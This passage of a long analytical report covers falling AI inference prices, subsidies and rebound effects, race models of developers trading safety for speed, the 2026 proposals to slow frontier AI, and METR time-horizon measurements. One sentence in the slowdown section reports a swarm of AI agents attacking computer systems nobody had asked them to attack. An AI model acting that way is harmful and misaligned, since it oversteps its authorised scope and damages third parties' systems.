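| Fall in price, all models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Fall in price, open-weight models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Competition (first row divided by second) | 1.2 | 2.5 |

Gundlach and colleagues slightly overstate hardware progress. They assume that hardware costs fall 30% a year, a factor of 1.43, but they cite Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 raises the algorithmic gain to about 3.5-fold.

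The estimate could also be off in the other direction, because a simple count of arithmetic leaves out a chip's memory and its connections to other chips, and running a large model depends heavily on both. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold. If new chips are improving faster at inference than at arithmetic, some of what looks like algorithmic progress may come from better hardware.

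The 3-fold figure also depends on which models the researchers include. Across all the open-weight models in the GPQA data, not just the best value ones, prices at a given score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware improved. The researchers attribute this to many developers aiming for something other than a cheap score on this benchmark, such as speed. To support their main estimate, they cite a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency with hardware held constant, but that appears to be the total gain for 2023 to 2025, which would be about 1.8-fold a year.

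Competition is the least certain of the three factors. It accounts for little of the fall on one benchmark and a good deal on the other, and the 90% interval for the total fall on AIME runs from 5-fold to 26-fold. Among models that score 40–60% on GPQA Diamond, closed-model prices dropped suddenly while open-weight prices did not, which looks more like a price cut than a technical advance.

The overall range, 5-fold to 10-fold a year, is far below an earlier Epoch AI estimate of roughly 10-fold to 1,000-fold, mainly because the earlier study used prices per token, which don't reflect any increase in the number of tokens per answer. In that older data, the price of scoring 87% or 88% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from $15 per million tokens in November 2023 to 18 cents in February 2025. The earlier study also covered the first months of the market, when prices may have fallen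 unusually fast, and had far fewer models for each benchmark.

Epoch's newer 13-fold figure does count tokens, so something else must explain the remaining difference. One likely cause is the period covered, because the data in *The Price of Progress* end before the sharp drop in FrontierMath prices in mid-2026. Another is the choice of benchmarks, since the two studies' figures for mathematics alone are fairly close, at 12-fold in one and 16-fold to 19-fold in the other. Prices also fall at very different rates for different levels of ability. Gundlach and colleagues found a 31-fold yearly fall for the highest band of GPQA scores and a 1.7-fold fall for the lowest, so any average depends on how many scores from each band it includes.

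### Are investors paying for the price cuts?

Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's summary, objected that AI companies lose money. If investors cover part of every bill, some of the fall in price comes from subsidies rather than better technology.

Subsidies can make prices fall faster than costs only if they cover a growing share of those costs. If a seller always charges half of its costs, its price falls at the same rate as its costs. A 13-fold yearly fall in price comes to about 2,200-fold over three years. If sellers charged full cost in 2023 but only a tenth of it by 2026, the true cost would still have fallen about 220-fold, or 6-fold a year. Even a subsidy that large would explain less than half of the price decline on a logarithmic scale.

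Anthropic's accounts suggest that its subsidy has, if anything, shrunk. At the end of 2025, the company was projecting a loss of $5.2 billion for the year on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to figures that Epoch AI compiled from press reports. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* says that the company took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $567 million. That loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching charitable donations, and the quarter would have been profitable without it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* puts revenue at $1.70 for every dollar spent on compute. These figures are averages for one company and don't cover the prices of OpenAI, whose models supply the GPQA example.

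Flat-rate subscriptions appear to be heavily subsidized for customers who use them fully. According to a blog post by the software company Arize, the research firm SemiAnalysis bought subscription plans, ran each to its limit, and found that a $200 ChatGPT Pro plan delivered work worth up to $14,000 a month at list prices. SemiAnalysis also estimates that serving a model costs around a quarter of the list price, which would mean such a customer costs OpenAI up to about $3,500 a month. This subsidy goes to subscribers, whereas Epoch's study uses token prices, which are well above the cost of serving if the one-quarter estimate is even roughly right.

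Prices for open-weight models fell by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. This drop is even harder to explain by subsidies, because a company that hosts someone else's model has less reason to sell access to it at a loss.

### Cheap answers and cheap work

A more serious worry is that developers can train a small model specifically for well-known tests, which makes the price of a score fall faster than the price of the ability it is supposed to measure. Epoch's researchers call this "benchmaxxing" and acknowledge the risk, though Hindustan Times judges that it can't explain the whole result. The results for chess and mystery games fit this view. Developers probably have less reason to tune for those puzzles than for mathematics, and the price fell more slowly but still at least 7-fold a year.

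Distillation adds to the problem, because distilled models often do better on benchmarks than on unfamiliar work. The best check would be a benchmark closer to real jobs, but evidence from such benchmarks is limited. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate from only 13 data points that the price falls 4.7-fold a year. The 90% interval ranges from a 32-fold yearly fall to a price increase.

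Even a sound benchmark leaves out much of the cost of getting work done. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's summary pointed out that a business also pays for failed attempts, the software around the model, and the person who signs off on the result. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) accounts for failed attempts by dividing the cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds. If an attempt costs $1 and half of attempts succeed, a correct answer costs $2 on average.

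If a model charges $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time, and a person spends $20 worth of time checking each attempt, a usable result costs (1 + 20) ÷ 0.5, or $42. A 13-fold fall in the model's price alone would reduce that to about $40, while a 90% success rate at the original price would reduce it to about $23. For work like this, reliability matters far more than the price of tokens. Where a computer can do the checking, as it can for many programming tasks, users get most of the savings from lower model prices.

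*Cost-of-Pass* tested two ways of using extra tokens to make answers more reliable: majority voting, in which a model answers several times and the most common answer is used, and self-refinement, in which a model revises its own work. Neither usually improved results enough to justify the expense. Costs are also hard to predict. Zou found that the same model could use up to 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens on one run of a question as on another.

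The 13-fold figure is a reasonable estimate of how fast benchmark answers get cheaper, but it is probably too high for finished work that people have to check.

### Why the total bill keeps rising

When a service becomes cheaper, people usually use more of it, which offsets part of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. If use grows enough to increase total consumption, they call it the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

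A hypothetical law firm pays $1.30 to have a model check a contract, and checks 1,000 contracts a month for $1,300. A year later the price is 10 cents. If the firm still checks 1,000 contracts a month, its bill falls to $100. If it checks 8,000 because it can now afford to include routine ones, the bill is $800, which is a rebound but still saves the firm money. If it also runs the model on every draft and attachment, for a total of 30,000 documents, it pays $3,000. Spending rises only when use grows by a larger factor than the price falls, which here means checking more than 13,000 documents a month.

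AI use seems to be growing much faster than its price is falling, so total spending is rising. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that token use grew more than 25-fold in a year. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts the whole industry's annualized revenue at $345 billion in October 2026, up 4.2-fold in a year. The two figures may not cover the same customers, but together they suggest that the average price of a token fell by a factor of about six while spending on tokens quadrupled. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a classic case of the Jevons paradox.

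Much of the growth comes from existing customers. Those who bought from Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025 spent, as a group, about ten times as much a year later. In a sample of 85,000 businesses that use the payments company Ramp, the share paying for Anthropic's services has barely grown since July 2026. Part of this growth in spending by existing customers comes from agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. By the end of July 2026, 17% of OpenAI's business users had taken up its coding agent, Codex, which accounted for 63% of the tokens that business users consumed.

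The Jevons paradox only partly explains why spending can rise as prices fall. Many customers also move to a better model, which may cost more per task than the one it replaces. Anthropic cut one component of its token prices, the charge for storing text that a model will reuse, by 75% for Claude Fable 5.1. The new model still cost $3.69 per task on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's set of tasks, compared with $3.14 for Fable 5, because its reasoning and answers were longer.

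Developers' own spending has risen too. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Compute spending on serving customers follows demand, but a developer might well spend more on new models even if demand for existing ones did not grow.

Scarcity can also push costs up in the short run. Anthropic normally books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand in the third quarter of 2026 exceeded what it had booked. Hindustan Times reports that the company bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at significantly higher prices. According to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth*, Anthropic owes another $70 billion for computing power and infrastructure over the following twelve months, so its spending is set to keep rising for a while regardless of token prices.

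### Does the newest ability keep getting more expensive?

Gundlach and colleagues found that while the price of a fixed score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, the cost of running the top-scoring model on the same benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. In an extreme case from late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

Some of the apparent progress therefore comes from higher spending. Among the best-value models, GPQA scores improved about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of running the benchmark constant. The slowdown was much smaller for AIME and SWE-bench Verified, perhaps because those scores gained more from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which developers adjust a model toward its successful attempts at problems.

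The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that this dependence on expensive inference will persist. He starts with two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. In one, about 100 times more inference compute raises the model's AIME score from 20% to 80%. In the other, about 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raises it only from 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. Going from 20% to 80% through training alone would therefore take two 100-fold increases, or 10,000 times more compute.

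Developers could make increases like that at first because they started from very little reinforcement learning. Ord expects such increases to become impractical soon, which would leave longer reasoning as the main source of further gains from this method. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but each user who wants longer reasoning has to pay for it separately.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this, including the point that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models use longer outputs. It questions the 10,000-fold figure, which rests on slopes read from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis. The training method can also change the slope. In one published comparison at a much smaller scale, a better method more than doubled it.

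Epoch's main reply is that any particular ability is only temporarily expensive. Smaller models learn to imitate larger ones, engineers find cheaper ways to run them, and newer models often reach an answer in fewer steps. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about 3-fold, but it did so in just eight months. The price study's nearly flat FrontierMath trend over the same period may refer to a different score. If prices fall 10-fold a year, which is Epoch's more optimistic assumption, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch cautions that the decline could slow, since very small models may never be good at long, open-ended tasks.

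The two positions are compatible, because Epoch describes one ability over time and Ord describes the best ability available at each date. But the reply leaves out that spending can keep rising for customers who wait for prices to fall, if they also keep upgrading. Suppose the cost of running the best model rises 5-fold a year, and any given ability becomes 10 times cheaper a year after it first appears. A customer who always stays one year behind then pays a fiftieth of what the leading model costs. Next year that customer will want this year's best ability, and the bill will have grown 5-fold, just as it has at the frontier.

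In response to Ord's argument, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research pointed out that whether that rise matters depends on what it would cost to have people do the same work. Suppose a model can do a task for $10 that would take a $100-an-hour professional one hour, so it costs 10% as much as the person. If its successor does eight-hour tasks for $80 each, the cost per task has risen 8-fold, but the ratio is still 10%. If those tasks cost $400 each, the ratio rises to 50%, and above $800 it would be cheaper to hire the professional.

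## Does competition push developers toward efficiency and speed?

Developers keep spending more on each new frontier model even though they know the same capability will soon be cheap. The usual explanation is that they are competing with each other. An older, broader explanation is that technology moves toward efficiency regardless of what anyone intends.

### Ellul's thesis

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made that case in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954 and in English in 1964. He used "technique" to mean any method that people arrive at by reasoning and adopt for its efficiency. The term covers office administration and propaganda as well as machines.

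Ellul argued that once people can measure two methods against each other, they no longer really choose between them. They adopt the more efficient one, because anyone who keeps the other falls behind. In his account, the process also sustains itself, because thousands of people make small improvements without an overall plan, and people then use more technique to solve the problems these improvements create. Ellul did not present this as a law of nature. A foreword to the American edition says the outcome becomes inevitable if people give up responsibility for their values.

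Critics usually reply that a method is efficient only relative to some goal, and that people and institutions set the goals. The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made this point in 1984 with the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s. It was excellent for athletic young men who wanted speed but dangerous for most other people, so whether it was better than other designs depended on the rider. Institutions also sometimes reject greater speed. The US Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner in 1971, and airliners today fly no faster than those of the late 1960s.

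Another weakness of Ellul's thesis as an explanation of AI progress is that it fits any rate of progress equally well. Formal models of races are more useful because they make the pressure depend on things that can change, such as the number of rivals.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

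The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins if e = 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if e = 1.

If two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 both start with complete safety, and neither knows how capable either team is, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, which is 1 at this point, so the higher chance of winning adds 0.01 to the team's expected value. The cut also adds a 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team wins, which subtracts 0.005. The team therefore benefits from lowering its safety, and the other team has the same reason to do so.

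As both teams keep cutting safety, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. At s = 0.5, a further cut gains 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005, and loses the same amount. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing course alone. The probability of disaster is 50%. Each team still has a 50% chance of winning, so neither gained an advantage by giving up safety.

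If enmity is only 0.5, the first cut gains a team 0.005 and loses it 0.005, so neither team has a reason to start, and the risk stays at zero. The general formula for this version is s = µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1, so extra teams lower safety in the same way as extra enmity does.

The paper also solves versions in which teams know their own capability or everyone's. With µ = 1, its formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

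| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Teams that know no one's capability, including their own, are always the safest. When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team cuts safety more to improve its chance of winning. When every team knows every other team's capability too, the risk depends on the size of the lead. The weaker of two teams can still win by cutting its safety far enough below the leader's, so the leader has to cut too, until the weaker team would rather lose than take the extra risk. This happens when the leader's safety level is s = lead/e, where e measures how much a team minds its rival winning. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead runs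 a 50% risk of disaster, and one that is only 0.1 ahead runs a 90% risk.

Adding competitors can lower the risk. When capability matters much more than corner-cutting (µ = 6), enmity is 0.5, and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from about 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a field of five.

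These percentages are not based on data, so they are not forecasts. The model also leaves out efficiency, because each team's capability is random and no team can invest in better methods. It also assumes that the first team to finish wins permanently.

A later model, in *To Regulate or Not* (2020) by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues, replaces the single finishing moment with repeated choices between following precautions and skipping them, which is faster but risks a setback. Developers copied whichever behaviour was more successful. This gave a different result, which depended on how close supremacy was. When it was close, developers who ignored safety tended to win, which left society worse off. When it was far off, the result also depended on how likely setbacks were, and under some conditions society did better if developers took more risks. Rules that would help in a short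 race could therefore do harm in a long one.

Enmity (e) is a fixed number in *Racing to the Precipice*, but the way people talk about AI can raise it. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI as a race is dangerous whether or not a race is under way. Governments that believe they are in a race start to treat foreign research as a threat and become less willing to talk or share safety work, which helps create the race they feared.

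### How long a lead lasts

In practice, an AI developer that pulls ahead keeps its lead for only a few months. During that time, it can charge more for a new ability than it could if competitors also sold it.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, using an Artificial Analysis score that is comparable across several years. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows daily until someone releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

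The lag shows no clear trend across earlier flagship releases. At launch, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind closed models, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Raschka also notes that closed developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the technical lag could be longer.

Other general measures give similar results. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its capabilities index. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, calculated a lag of 4.4 months from METR's time horizons, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

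Open-weight models lag further behind in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on Epoch's cybersecurity index. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The gap was about four months on short, separate tasks and about seven in simulated attacks on whole networks, though the institute had fewer tests of network attacks.

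The gaps between the closed developers are even smaller. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score on Epoch's general index in October 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon not far behind.

Customers still spend heavily on the best closed models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that directs developers' requests to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used models by token count in August 2026 were open-weight. Yet closed providers took 96% of the revenue between May and September 2025, Tom's Hardware reports. The two figures are about a year apart, and closed providers did not earn all of that revenue by having better models. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* attributes much of the preference for closed models to the work of deploying and managing an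 open one.

A developer has good reason to hurry when its lead is valuable but short. Suppose a new model earns an extra $500 million a month until a rival matches it, and the nearest rival needs four months to do so. The lead is worth $2 billion. The developer loses $750 million if it holds the model back for six weeks while the rival keeps to its schedule, but if the rival also waits six weeks, the developer still earns the full $2 billion, six weeks later.

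### What followers do to the leaders

Competition can also encourage efficiency, especially among developers with fewer chips. Epoch AI describes three ways for them to catch up: finding better algorithms and data faster than the leaders do, copying the leaders' innovations, and training on data that the leaders' models generate. Only the first could take a follower into the lead, but copying is enough to end the leader's premium.

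*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) describes the resulting worry among investors. If open models stay good enough at a fraction of the cost, AI models could become interchangeable commodities, and leading developers' profit margins would collapse. A developer can delay this by cutting its own costs or by selling an ability that nobody else sells yet.

Mozilla and Anthropic's Dario Amodei disagree about how much followers have sped up efficiency gains. Business Standard reports that Mozilla attributes much of the fall in prices to open models, because Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek cut prices sharply in 2024 and the rest of the market had to respond. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, a 2025 ChinaTalk interview, Amodei said that costs had already been falling and that DeepSeek's model followed the same trend. Both have an interest in the answer, since Mozilla campaigns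 for open models and Amodei's company sells closed ones.

Mozilla and Amodei may also both be right, because Mozilla is describing prices and Amodei is describing costs. A new competitor can force sellers to accept thinner margins within weeks, even if no one has found a better method. *The Price of Progress* fits this reading, since it attributes more of the fall in price to better algorithms than to competition.

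### Other explanations for the pace

A developer with no rivals would still want cheaper inference, because any savings on serving customers would be profit, but it would have less reason to hurry. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a competitor does, since part of the new profit only replaces profit it was already making. Arrow's point applies less when a better model opens up new markets, and the possible markets for AI are enormous. According to Quartz, Amodei has called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". Money on that scale would attract investment even without a close rival.

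Scientific momentum explains much of the gain in training efficiency. The 8-month halving time for training compute mostly reflects progress in the years before ChatGPT created a mass market at the end of 2022. Google researchers developed the Transformer and published it for anyone to use. Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun have no product to sell, although the speedrun is also a competition.

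The argument that competition pushes developers is stronger for speed than for efficiency. Researchers were finding more efficient methods before the commercial race began, and a monopolist would want them too. But a monopolist would have little reason to worry about a six-week delay.

Rivalry between states is hard to separate from rivalry between companies, because each gives people a reason to support the other. According to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, China treats open-weight models as a means to its goal of leading in AI by 2030 and supports their developers through a state fund of about $8 billion, among other channels. Such support keeps trailing developers in the market when they might otherwise run out of money.

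The United States tries to slow Chinese developers by restricting exports of advanced chips. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that tighter rules on renting chips abroad had allegedly led Zhipu, the developer of GLM, to delay its releases. Together with stronger defences against distillation, the rules could widen Chinese developers' lag to as much as nine months. Rivalry between states can therefore slow some developers as well as speed others up.

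Competition may mainly affect whether politicians in the United States think the country can risk slowing AI development. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that the fear of China catching up is more psychological than technical, because people mistake China's ambitions and resources for ability.

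Her examples include electricity and talent. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power can't replace the advanced chips that Chinese developers lack. Of 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

Qian's account is close to the process that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about, though the evidence for the psychology is mostly conversations and commentary. The account also weakens the argument that a bigger lead would make a slowdown possible, because politicians can always ask for a larger lead if nobody can say how large is enough.

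### The 2026 attempts to slow down

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but this required little of them because it did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

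On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains that agreements between competitors could break antitrust law, so governments might have to grant limited exemptions.

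Rival companies quickly supported the call. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised evaluators the same access, and that xAI's founder Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. The US and Chinese governments were hostile. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay in The Algorithmic Bridge newsletter, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

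The reactions are consistent with a race that most participants would like to slow but none wants to leave unless others do. But they are weak evidence, because a chief executive can endorse a collective slowdown without having to act on it while governments are blocking it. The promise about evaluators is a better test, since companies could keep it without waiting for others. Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by December companies had let evaluators in but had not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property. If so, competition had already weakened the easiest of the three steps.

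Anthropic made a larger sacrifice, announcing on November 30 that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that it also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to safety. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

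Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, so investors didn't seem to mind. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the stock because MSCI was adding it to its indexes at the day's close. The post also gives other reasons to be sceptical of the delay. Outsiders can't check the original date, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, and it kept releasing new products, including one ten days before it went public.

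In the same October post, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a good part of a lead of several months. This looks like a bigger sacrifice. It is his own account, but if it is accurate, a leading developer can delay a finished product for four months and still be near the front afterwards.

Slowing one company's product is much easier than slowing the arrival of dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's six-week training delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

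Anthropic's other commitment should have a larger effect if it lasts. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research into greater capabilities. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, which would raise the delay to about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. These figures are all medians from very wide distributions, but they are still useful for comparing the measures. A waiting period has more effect than a pause in one training run because it slows the process by which each model helps build the next, while the rest of the research continues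 during a pause.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks even this is far too little. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

Amodei defends staying in the race on the grounds that competition can also spread good practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few such messages, the other companies usually take an interest in it. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and concedes that it works best for the leading company, which also speeds up the field by being ahead. Mowshowitz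 replies that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices, and that this is not worthwhile if the best practices are still inadequate.

A company can slow down alone only by as much as its lead, and Amodei applies the same limit to countries. He argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese companies will pull ahead. The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* faces the same problem, since the safety it can maintain is its lead divided by the enmity. Amodei wants to lengthen the American lead with export controls while also seeking Chinese cooperation, but the Global Times's response suggests that the controls may also raise the enmity.

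Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead, so it would probably require a deal with China. In July, the AI Futures Project had proposed a temporary joint pause. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set politics and greed aside.

Talks between the US and Chinese governments have produced much less. In September, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help prevent a misunderstanding in a crisis, but it would not limit how fast either country develops AI.

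## How fast are AI systems becoming more capable, and is the pace rising?

Amodei's proposed limits on the rate of AI progress would require a way to measure it. People mostly rely on two measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. On both, the best models have improved faster since 2024 than before. It is less clear how much faster, or how far the gains carry over to ordinary work.

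### From timed tasks to a time horizon

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and the model is usually several times faster.

METR first times people on its tasks. The set it introduced in January 2026 had 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from about a second of human work to more than 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people are mostly contractors with around five years' experience, who get the same instructions as the models and work as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the influence of one very slow attempt. For example, times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours instead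 of two and a half. METR used an expert's estimate for tasks with no usable human times, which made up 29% of the set according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

Each model then attempts every task six to eight times, with software that lets it use tools, and an automatic scorer marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results:

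probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and β controls how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

On this curve, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, roughly where METR placed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, would have a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour task, 66% for a four-hour task and 82% for a one-hour task. Its 80% horizon would be about 71 minutes. Two people can therefore describe the same model as able to do a day and a half of work or about an hour of it, depending on how often they need it to succeed.

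A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The readings so far

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives most of the series below. METR added the last entry, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on those 228 tasks, so 16 hours is best treated as a minimum.

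| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (95% interval 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The old series ends there. On November 20, 2026, METR published a replacement, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, for instance, and its staff found none of them useful.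 The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Some higher figures are calculated from other measures instead of tested directly. Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate relies on a relationship between index scores and time horizons that researchers derived from weaker models.

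The original paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) revised its estimates in January, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53 more. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours went from 14 to 31. The doubling times changed too, for recent years:

| Models released from | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
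|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR did not retest the earliest models, so the 196-day figure in the new column relies partly on old measurements. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* puts growth since 2024 at about 10-fold a year, compared with 3-fold before. That rate is closer to the results from the old tasks than to those from the new ones. On either set of tasks, recent growth is much faster than the well-known seven-month doubling time implies.

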